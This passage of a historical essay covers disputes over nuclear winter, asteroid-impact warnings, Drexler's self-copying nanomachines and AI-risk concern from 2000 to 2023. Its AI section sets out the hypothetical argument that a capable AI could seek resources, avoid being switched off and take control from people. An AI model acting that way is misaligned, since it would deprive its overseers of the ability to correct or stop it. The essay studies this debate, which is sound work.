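Martin traced much of the dispute to a disagreement about what the scientists had to prove. Sagan's side wanted to show that the worst case was possible, while the critics wanted to know the most likely outcome and asked for strong evidence that it would be severe. Martin thought that the choice of scenarios, the sharp threshold for disaster and the emphasis on land temperatures pushed readers towards the worst case. He was even more critical of a companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, which raised the possibility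 of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die, including people in places such as Tasmania, which has a mild ocean climate, hydroelectric power and many sheep. He also noted that Sagan's critics built no models of their own.

Three-dimensional models soon gave milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on the problem early on, said that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name, though they denied that the milder results overturned the basic finding. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), by the critic Russell Seitz, reprints a letter in which he said that better models had "dramatically reduced" the projected cooling. Turco, Toon and the rest of the original five disagreed in 1990, writing in *Climate and Smoke* that the many corrections had largely cancelled each other out.

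*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a later study that simulated a large war with a modern climate model. The study found a cooling of 7 to 8 °C that lasted for years, with 4 °C remaining after a decade. In the 1983 scenario, land became much colder, but temperatures stayed below average for only about 300 days. The critics were right that the first model exaggerated the initial cold, but the model may also have greatly underestimated how long the cold would last.

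### Publicity, politics and personality

Critics also complained that the publicity came before the paper. The organisers of the Washington conference had hired a public relations firm in April 1983, and its campaign cost $100,000. Maccabee thought this was more like an attempt to manipulate the stock market than honest inquiry. The timing doesn't affect whether soot cools the Earth, and Sagan said in Parade that more than 100 scientists had already scrutinised the results. The publicity brought Sagan attention, but for nearly two months most other scientists had to answer reporters' questions about a paper they hadn't read, which irritated the people best able to vouch for him.

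Seitz made the charge of political motive most fully in 1986, in the magazine The National Interest. He accused the peace movement of advertising a guess as fact, and he quoted eminent physicists mocking the science. Turco replied that Seitz was a stock investment consultant dabbling in atmospheric physics. Martin found this inaccurate, since Seitz had a Harvard appointment and had published peer-reviewed work. Martin also wrote to the physicists. Freeman Dyson didn't believe he had called the paper "absolutely atrocious", as Seitz had reported. Richard Feynman couldn't remember whether his quotation was exact. Sagan's group had said that Victor Weisskopf forcefully denied his quotation, but Weisskopf told Martin that he might have called the science "unreliable", and that he thought nuclear winter was unproved but plausible. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called it "humbug".

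Both sides had political motives. Sagan opposed the arms race before he had a climate model to support his position, and a scientist who wants a result may choose assumptions that favour it. Teller wanted a missile shield, and Ross points out that the weapons laboratories stood to gain from a military build-up. These motives give a listener a reason to check the assumptions, but little help in deciding who is right. Even if nuclear winter was a real danger, the policy conclusion was open to dispute, since Maccabee thought the danger would strengthen the case for missile defence, civil defence and more accurate weapons.

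Some of the criticism was about Sagan himself. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Buckley's magazine, National Review, called nuclear winter a fraud and ran a cover story headed "Flat-Earth Sagan Falls off the End of the World". Sagan wore his hair long for a professor, dressed fashionably and appeared constantly on television. None of this had any bearing on whether the climate model was right, but it made him easy to stereotype as an eccentric activist.

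### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan gave his critics a much better argument in the autumn of 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan warned publicly that the smoke might cause a small nuclear winter and damage harvests across Asia. Of his four co-authors, only Turco agreed. Pollack, Toon and Ackerman could not see how enough smoke would reach the stratosphere. The wells burned from January 1991 and the smoke blackened the sky over most of Kuwait, but the disaster Sagan had warned of did not follow.

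Morrison, who admired Sagan, calls this his worst scientific mistake. Sagan had worded the forecast carefully, saying only that nobody could show the fires would not seriously affect the climate. But the same could be said of almost any feared outcome, and listeners understandably heard a prediction. The episode damaged the credibility of nuclear winter as a whole, and Toon and Pollack were especially disillusioned.

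The fires were a weak test of the 1983 theory. A firestorm in a city can drive smoke much higher than burning wells scattered across a desert, and three of the five authors had expected the smoke from the wells to stay low. The failed forecast was better evidence about Sagan's judgement. He had made it publicly even though most of his own team thought it was wrong, so it was reasonable for listeners to trust him less afterwards.

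### What the warning cost him

In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences, which elects leading American researchers, considered Sagan for membership. Someone objected in the first round of voting, which forced a full debate. Sagan needed two-thirds of the final vote and received barely half. The story reached the newspapers, and many people have since attributed his rejection to his activism.

Morrison gives a broader explanation. He writes that most colleagues considered Sagan's research adequate for membership "if not compelling", and thought that his editing of a leading journal, his government service and his work with the public should have been enough to elect him. But Sagan had made enemies and inspired jealousy. Scientists have since used the term "Sagan effect" for the belief that a researcher who is popular with the public must be a weaker scientist. This belief can influence a vote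 even though it seems to be mistaken on average. In 2008, Pablo Jensen and colleagues found that researchers at France's national research centre who engaged more with the public also had stronger academic records.

The timing supports Morrison, because resentment of Sagan was well established before he said anything about nuclear winter. Harvard denied him tenure in 1967, sixteen years before the nuclear winter paper, partly because some colleagues thought he wanted a larger role than a researcher's. In 1980 Time reported complaints that he was driven by ego, overstated his case and blurred fact with speculation.

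The warning may still have affected the result. The vote came soon after the failed Kuwait forecast, and Sagan would have been elected if another sixth of the voters had supported him. An old resentment could account for most of the opposition and nuclear winter for the rest. Academy votes are secret, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Morrison was also Sagan's friend and former student, and he might prefer to attribute the opposition to jealousy rather than to a low opinion of Sagan's research.

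In other respects Sagan kept his standing. The American Physical Society gave an award for physics in the public interest to Sagan, his four co-authors, and Crutzen and Birks. He discussed nuclear winter with Pope John Paul II, and in 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence to Reagan. Two years after rejecting him, the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, and in the mid-1990s he advised the head of NASA. His clearest loss was time. In the early 1980s he told colleagues planning the Galileo mission to Jupiter that he would do little on it for a year or so because he was busy trying to prevent a nuclear holocaust. By 1990 the public had lost interest, and the book he wrote with Turco sold only a few thousand copies.

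His co-authors had a very different experience, although they had done most of the science. The astronomer David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, says Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper, and his name came last on it. Yet the public tended to associate nuclear winter with him alone. Letting him attract the attention gave the NASA scientists some protection, since they had more to fear from their employer than Sagan did with his endowed chair at a private university. Toon kept working on nuclear winter for decades and became one of its leading researchers.

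The comparison suggests that critics were responding to Sagan's fame as well as to the theory. But he also said more than the others, writing about extinction for a mass audience, demanding deep cuts in weapons and taking the Kuwait forecast to the press. His co-authors may have escaped attack because they were less famous or because they stayed closer to their results.

### The science in 2025 and 2026

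Research on nuclear winter almost stopped between 1994 and 2006. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to impractical policy proposals, persistent scientific uncertainties and the mixing of science with politics. Work resumed in 2007 with studies of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The first found that average land temperatures would be 1 to 2 °C lower for years and that rain and snow would decrease by 10%.

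In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, published a simulation of the same India–Pakistan scenario, using the same climate model as an earlier team, which had found a global cooling that reached 1.6 °C after five years. In the Los Alamos simulation, much less soot reached the upper atmosphere, and the team found only modest effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter. Toon and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a fire unlike those that would follow an attack on a crowded city. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much there would be to burn and whether a firestorm would form. Scientists at Livermore then ran their own simulations and found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier team had.

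Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own. It noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have, and it proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It found some of the greatest uncertainties at the start of the causal chain, in what burns and what the smoke contains, and recommended that different teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results.

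According to Ross, the research the committee reviewed broadly agrees that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but studies conflict over whether that much soot would get there. He sees a lasting split between university scientists, who tend to find severe effects, and weapons laboratories, which tend to play them down. The split is real but not consistent, since Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found severe cooling in 1983 and an intermediate result in its recent work.

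At the end of 2026, Sagan's basic mechanism is widely accepted, but the threshold he wanted governments to stay below is still unknown. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027, the first UN study of nuclear winter since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained.

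## Asteroid impacts and self-copying nanomachines

Sagan and Teller had fought over nuclear winter, but by 1993 both accepted that a large asteroid or comet could wreck civilisation and that astronomers should start by looking for the dangerous ones. Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Teller still refused to meet Sagan or write a joint paper with him. Each man saw the danger as a reason for something he already wanted, space exploration for Sagan and bigger nuclear bombs for Teller. Still, their agreement gave listeners who distrusted one of them less excuse for ignoring the danger.

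Journalists and officials laughed at warnings about asteroid impacts for years, then mostly stopped. Eric Drexler, an engineer who warned in 1986 that microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control, also faced ridicule. He eventually withdrew the most famous part of his warning.

### The giggle factor

The case for worrying about asteroids rests largely on counting craters. Geologists used rocks from the Apollo landings to date parts of the Moon's surface, and the number of craters on a surface of known age shows how often large objects arrive. According to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, a chance of one in a thousand per century. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist, wrote this history as a participant who had helped to raise the alarm.

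*Impact lethality and risks in today's world* gives odds of about one in several hundred thousand per year that an asteroid wider than 1.5 kilometres will hit Earth, which might kill a quarter of humanity. If one strike every 500,000 years kills 1.5 billion people, the average is 3,000 deaths a year. Chapman puts the average in the hundreds. Either figure is comparable to the toll of some familiar natural disasters, but almost every century has no such deaths and a very rare one has more than a billion. Chapman wanted astronomers to search for asteroids, but thought many other hazards, mostly medical, accidental or related to war, deserved more urgent attention.

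In 1981 NASA brought scientists and military experts together at Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss the danger of asteroid impacts, but their report never came out. Some suspected that NASA had suppressed it because the group had discussed destroying asteroids with nuclear explosives. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it.

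Chapman and Morrison met resistance from colleagues. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected their abstract, partly for fear that raising a present danger would distort discussion of the distant past. After an appeal, the organisers allowed them a poster but not a talk. Later the editors of Science declined to send their paper out for review, and Nature published it in 1994.

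American astronomers called the wider reaction the "giggle factor", which the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* explains as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings as if they came from Chicken Little, the hen who thinks the sky is falling. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists mocked him, though they had already been doing so. The experts gave people some reason to laugh. In 1989 NASA exaggerated how close an asteroid had come to hitting the Earth, and in 1992 the astronomer Brian Marsden mistakenly announced that a comet might hit it in 2126.

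### Telescopes and bombs

In 1990 a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop one. Morrison chaired the group that worked on finding them, the Spaceguard Survey Committee, which took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Its 1992 report proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. With them, astronomers would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years. The search would miss many comets, so it would cover about three-quarters of the total danger. If none of the objects it found were on a collision course, the estimated risk would fall to a quarter of the original figure without anyone having to deflect an asteroid.

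The meeting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on how to stop an asteroid did the cause a lot of harm. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had argued that very small asteroids were a great danger, and many participants came with plans to shoot them down using technology from the missile shield. According to Chapman, such objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Others proposed using antimatter. The organisers kept reporters out, which left them wondering what was going on. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Some critics also suspected astronomers of wanting money for telescopes.

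The suspicion was reasonable, and it drew attention to flawed work. But it spread to the sound argument about large asteroids, which didn't depend on Wood's analysis. Chapman had his name taken off the Los Alamos report. NASA sent Congress short versions of both studies in 1993, printed very few copies and issued no press release. Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought the search would compete with the basic research he preferred.

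### After the comet

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, which amateur astronomers could see from their gardens. Astronomers learned little from this about the danger to the Earth, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often. But people who had thought of such collisions as science fiction could now see the effects of a real one.

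Congress asked for a plan at once, but the money didn't follow. Shoemaker's committee proposed a ten-year search costing about $60 million. NASA forwarded the plan in August 1995 but recommended against starting, because of budget pressures. In March 1998 astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, would hit the Earth in 2028, and corrected themselves a day later. Chapman thought the mistake undermined public confidence in astronomers' calculations, but it also prompted Congress to hold new hearings, just before two films about impacts were released. That year NASA planned to find 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. It was spending less than $2 million a year on the search, and experts estimated that $4 million a year might be enough to finish it in twenty years. In 2000, six years after the comet, the Los Angeles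 Times found the programme years behind schedule and astronomers still complaining about the giggle factor.

The ridicule faded as astronomers found more asteroids. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reported that they had found well over half of an estimated 1,100 asteroids wider than a kilometre. In 2011 NASA announced that the share found had passed 90%. In September 2022, in a test called DART, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. By then the US government had been treating asteroids as an ordinary responsibility for years, so the test can't have made the subject respectable.

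The asteroid 2024 YR4 showed how much had changed since 1998. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and calculated that it might hit the Earth in 2032. It was roughly 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. NASA's estimate of the odds of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to a few thousandths of 1% within a week.

The estimated chance of an impact normally rises before it falls. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass through a strip of space 100 Earths long, and is equally likely to cross it at any point. If the Earth is in the strip, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better measurements shorten the strip, so the chance rises while the Earth is still inside it, reaching 3% when the strip is 33 Earths long. Once the Earth is outside the strip, the chance drops to almost nothing. In 2025 officials published each new figure,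 explained that the odds would probably fall, and rated the asteroid on a ten-point scale that astronomers had adopted in 1999. Few people treated the result as a false alarm.

It is hard to say exactly why people stopped laughing, because so much changed at once. The calculation can't have been enough, since astronomers had it by 1981. The Jupiter collision gave people something to see, but the following year NASA still declined to pay for the search. In the long run, it probably mattered more that asteroids can be counted cheaply. Astronomers could report progress towards a number that everybody accepted, and no industry had to give anything up. The expensive and frightening part of the remedy, nuclear weapons in space, could wait until somebody found an asteroid that needed it.

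No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but hardly anyone would call Chapman a failed prophet. He put the odds of an impact at one in a thousand per century, so a few decades without one are to be expected.

### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler could offer none of this. Nobody had built the self-copying machines he feared, so there was nothing to see or count, and chemists disputed the calculation.

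Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The book describes "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by guiding molecules into place. Drexler expected people to use them to make almost anything cleanly, to repair ageing bodies and to settle the solar system. He popularized the word "nanotechnology" as a name for this vision. He also warned that both self-copying assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth.

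The danger is that the number of machines doubles with each round of copying. Drexler imagined a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After 36 doublings, which take ten hours, one machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material long before. "Grey goo" was the nickname for the worst case, in which escaped machines use the living world as raw material.

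Others spread the fear much further. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. In the article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril*, where he rejected Joy's call to give up research on self-copying technologies and argued that they were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Two years later the novelist Michael Crichton made nanotechnology the menace of his thriller *Prey*.

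Drexler's position was closer to Kurzweil's. He thought the danger made it essential for the United States and its allies to do the research vigorously, so he was promoting the technology as well as warning about it, which makes his case unusual. Unlike Chapman, who warned about asteroids that astronomers already knew existed, Drexler had to persuade people that his machines were possible before either his hopes or his fears made sense.

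### The exchange with Smalley

The best-known person he failed to persuade was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel prize in 1996 and was a leading advocate of federal money for nanotechnology. In 2001 Smalley argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a chemical reaction to control it, and that there is no room for that many "fingers" because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

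Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces the four letters in which the two men debated the subject in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the fingers that Smalley said an assembler would need to handle individual atoms, and that enzymes, the molecules that carry out reactions in living cells, work without them. Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from and pointed out that they work in water, so an assembler that relied on them couldn't make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use tiny conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together at the right spot and angle. The atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so they would not need to be handled separately.

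Smalley wasn't satisfied. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. He thought that very few reactions would work reliably, and that Drexler had given him no convincing reason to think otherwise. Then he described a visit to schools near Houston, where he had read 30 essays by pupils. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

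The New Atlantis, a journal whose account favours Drexler, presents this as the moment Smalley gave up scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal. That is unfair, because most of the letter is about chemistry. But the children's fear had no bearing on whether assemblers could work. It also mattered to Smalley because, as Baum notes, he believed talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

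The magazine's format probably exaggerated the two men's disagreement. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that science magazines helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps, which attracted readers. A debate between "possible" and "impossible" left out many people with intermediate views, such as the view that a few useful reactions might work.

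### Shut out of nanotechnology

While the letters were appearing, Congress was deciding how to spend a large amount of money on nanotechnology. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme announced in 2000, mostly supported research on small particles, thin coatings and electronic parts. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced how this happened, using 16 interviews and thousands of pages of newsletters, news stories and congressional hearings. They found that Drexler and other futurists had made the government and the public receptive to nanotechnology by telling stories about it. Scientists then applied the word to many kinds of research at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, and the futurists lost their place in the field.

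In 2003 the House passed a bill ordering a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his idea, was feasible. The final law limited the study to molecular self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a pattern on their own, as water does when it freezes. Chemists already knew this was possible. An industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had asked Senator John McCain's staff for the change. Its vice-president, Nathan Tinker, gave its reasons in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image* (2004). He said that the government should back technologies with a likely market within about fifteen years, and that a $5 million study would only gather Drexler's writings and information about things nobody had done.

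The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, was much ruder. He wrote of "Drexlerians" and "other denizens of their mom's basements". According to The New Atlantis, he also told a law professor who supported Drexler that his claims were like those of a drunk who thinks bugs are crawling under his skin. These insults portray their targets as eccentric or ill, and they would have worked equally well against a correct warning.

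Drexler kept his audience and his institute, but the field that had grown up under his word, "nanotechnology", showed little interest in him. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, says that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade, and that the organisers of the federal programme deliberately invited no speakers on it and gave it no money. He blames a misreading of his book, which had said that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and be harmless. Films and games left that out, he says, and scientists who worked on coatings then had to answer for dangerous machines they had never proposed.

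### Withdrawing grey goo

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that machines that don't copy themselves could do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway copier would need. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the runaway scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still thought that physics allowed it, but he now stressed the danger of what people might deliberately do with molecular manufacturing, including making weapons.

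Asked what he would have done differently, he said he would still have described the risks but under a duller name, "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have attracted less notice. He also wished he had been quicker to describe a factory the size of a desktop printer, with rubber feet and a fan, instead of swarms of tiny bugs.

Drexler deserves credit for revising a famous idea in public, but he was slow to do it. By his own account, researchers had begun to discard small self-copying machines more than a decade earlier, and his 1992 technical book already used factories instead. In the meantime, Joy wrote his essay and Crichton wrote his novel. The revision also did little to satisfy critics like Smalley. In Schachter's experiment, students welcomed the dissenter who adopted their view, but Drexler changed his mind only about the accident. He still thought the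 factories could be built, which Smalley considered impossible.

### Money or chemistry?

Drexler's supporters see all this as a field protecting its funding, and they have good evidence that the motive existed. Smalley feared losing public support, and the industry group lobbied against the study that might have settled the dispute. The politicians who voted for the money had also heard Drexler's promises. In the House debate, one congressman looked forward to "an age of self-replication". Researchers conveniently benefited from such hopes while dismissing the fears that came from the same book.

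But chemists could also reject the idea on its merits. Even a chemist with no grant to protect could have read Drexler's letters to Smalley and remained unconvinced. Drexler had calculations and simulations but no working assembler and no agreed way to build one. The burden of proof was on him because he was claiming that a whole new kind of chemistry would work.

The closest thing to a neutral assessment came from the National Research Council. Congress had asked it only about self-assembly, but its committee decided to consider molecular manufacturing as well. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), concludes that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental support for many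 of the key ideas. It compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets, which turned out to be right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It also reported that most scientists in the field thought it was too early to say what such systems could do.

This gives some support to Tinker's prediction that a study would not get far, but none to Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible. Refusing to pay for a factory that nobody knew how to build was reasonable, and the lack of experiments is enough to explain the refusal. It doesn't explain the insults or the lobbying against a $5 million study, in which the wish to protect funding seems to have played a part. Drexler welcomed the committee's verdict as the first competent review in twenty years, though the committee had also said that money should go to researchers who could produce experimental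 demonstrations. As of the end of 2026, nobody has publicly shown a factory of the kind he described.

### Why mistaken warnings belong in the study

People who write about warners tend to choose those who turned out to be right, which can make ridicule look like a sign of truth. Suppose that ten of every hundred warnings of catastrophe are sound, and that listeners ridicule 80% of both the sound warnings and the others. A historian who studies only the ten sound warnings will find that listeners ridiculed eight of them. But listeners ridiculed 80 warnings in all, and the eight sound ones are a tenth of those, the same share as among all hundred warnings. In this example, ridicule doesn't help a listener judge whether a warning is sound. To find out whether it does in real life, someone has to count the ridiculed warners who were wrong.

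*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, has this problem. Clarke and Eddy studied people who had correctly foreseen disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, identified what the cases had in common, and used those features to assess people who warn of future dangers, including Morrison on asteroids and Yudkowsky on AI. Mistaken warners may also be expert, persistent and unpopular, so without a comparable group of them, nobody can tell which of the shared features go with being right.

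In 1992, people treated the asteroid warning much as they treated Drexler's. Both warnings came from people with technical training, and both had attracted wild popular versions and suspicions about motive. The asteroid warning was easier to check, though, because astronomers who distrusted Chapman could count craters and asteroids themselves, while chemists who distrusted Drexler had no machine to test.

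Drexler's warning is still an imperfect example of a false alarm. He feared what would happen if people built a self-copying machine, and they haven't built it, so the forty years since 1986 are a weak test of whether it would have copied itself out of control. The better evidence against grey goo is that Drexler, its best-known proponent, decided that nobody would need such a machine, even though he had every reason to defend the idea. Cases as well documented as his are rare, apart from some failed religious predictions. Scholars and reporters recorded what became of him because he had given a word to a field that received billions of dollars.

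## Worry about AI from 2000 to 2023

Drexler's 1986 book warned about thinking machines as well as assemblers, and in the 1990s a group of futurists called the Extropians discussed both with enthusiasm. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode on the group's history, describes their long debates on an email list about Mars colonies, living for centuries and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Many members hoped that superintelligence would cure death. Some wore metal tags to show that a company would freeze their heads when they died, so that later generations could revive them. But the email list also included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

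Yudkowsky, who had left school without a diploma, joined the list at about sixteen and argued so well and so often that he soon dominated it. At seventeen, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 article in Jacobin, he published a manifesto demanding a superintelligence that would solve all of humanity's problems. In 2000 he helped found an organization to build one, the Singularity Institute, which the investor Peter Thiel later supported. Then he came to believe that nobody knew how to control such a machine. By 2008, when he wrote about his change of mind, the institute was studying the dangers of superintelligence instead of trying to build it.

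Yudkowsky and his colleagues rarely wrote for journals. They published mostly on their own websites and on LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009. Many newcomers found the forum through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

### The argument

The argument assumes that engineers will eventually build AI that is better than people at planning, research and persuasion. Such a system might improve its own design, so its lead could grow quickly. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off, so a capable system has a reason to seek control even if nobody gave it that aim. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about as a goal, or how to check that a system has adopted it. A system with a slightly wrong goal and a large enough advantage could therefore take what people need to live, without malice, much as people have wiped out other species.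 Developers might deploy such a system even if they knew the danger. Krueger (2023) suggests in *Facing AI extinction* that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. If 100 developers each took that gamble independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Critics dispute several of these steps. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun says that AI systems won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Hinton replies that gaining more control is a natural subgoal of any goal. Whether he is right depends on how persistently future systems pursue their goals, and in 2000 there were no systems on which to test this.

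### The claim, the people and the setting

The claim that machines would take control from humans was made long before the 1990s, by someone more respected than the people who took it up then. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory behind modern computers, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. But he didn't ask anyone to change their plans.

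By 2000, warnings of an AI catastrophe sounded odd mainly because they assumed that machines would match human intelligence. Krueger explains that after several cycles of hype and disappointment in AI, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks. People who welcomed human-level AI, including those whose work the advocates feared, met some of the same ridicule. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, when DeepMind began in 2010, admitting that you expected human-level AI soon could get you "laughed out of the room".

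The people who worried about AI were odd in other ways, but this had little bearing on the argument. Someone who badly wants a machine to cure death may overestimate how soon it will arrive, but wishful thinking should also make that person expect it to be friendly. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, sees the fear and the hope as parts of one project. She argues that transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, made their cause respectable by presenting it as safety work. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, became the main source of support for work on AI risk.

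Academics had a better reason to ignore work posted on forums. A researcher can't read everything, and peer review at least shows that some specialists have checked a paper. A forum essay may be just as good, but an outsider has to read it to find out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

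### Respectable allies and continued ridicule

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's leading scholarly society, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the panel's conclusion that its members were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". They had reviewed earlier writing on machines that design better machines and doubted that this would happen.

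Five years later Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He had been on the Extropians' list and made much the same argument as Yudkowsky, but he was a professor at Oxford and the university's press published the book. The academic setting also affected who got the credit. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) credits Bostrom as the first to describe alignment as a separate, preventive line of research, in 2011 and 2014, although Yudkowsky had been writing about it for a decade by then.

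Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the worry a supporter inside computer science. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter with a research agenda that Russell had helped to write, and thousands of people signed it. The letter asked for research on making AI beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls" and didn't mention extinction, so Yampolskiy reads too much into it when he takes such letters as evidence of a broad consensus on AI risk. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described practical safety problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase, which researchers could work on without saying they feared a catastrophe.

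People who did mention it still faced mockery. Around 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared the fear of AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In early 2016 a Washington think-tank gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Ng's joke made a serious argument that a distant problem can wait until its shape is clearer. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. They disagreed about how much warning people would get.

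Yampolskiy collected dozens of insults, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "nerd Apocalypse". Others called the community a cult. Yampolskiy also uses loaded language himself, comparing doubters to people who deny climate change, though he concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker.

### Keeping quiet at work

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, began specialising in AI safety in about 2021. He told Toronto Life that he feared for his students' chances of getting hired, and that his own opportunities might dry up if he seemed like "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes a similar remark by Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Duvenaud's account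 of his own fears is better evidence because he gave it directly to a reporter, while PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI and gives no date for Clune's remark. Yampolskiy describes more direct pressure. After two researchers wrote about how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them with concerns about the paper's possible effect on research funding.

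Nearly all this testimony comes from people who later spoke up, and someone who stayed silent because the argument seemed weak would have no such fear to report. Worried or potentially worried people also kept quiet for reasons other than fear for their careers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun, has said he didn't want to think too much about whether his life's work was dangerous. Krueger found that many colleagues who dismissed the arguments didn't know them.

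Anonymous surveys suggest what researchers thought privately. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of human-level AI, and the median estimate was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents to the 2023 survey again put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that had held the 2009 panel, refused to take part because he thought the questions adopted a doomer's point of view. If others like him also refused, the figure is too high. But the same bias probably affected the first survey, so it can't easily explain why the two medians were alike. Researchers' private estimates seem to have changed little in seven years, even though what they were willing to say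 in public changed a great deal.

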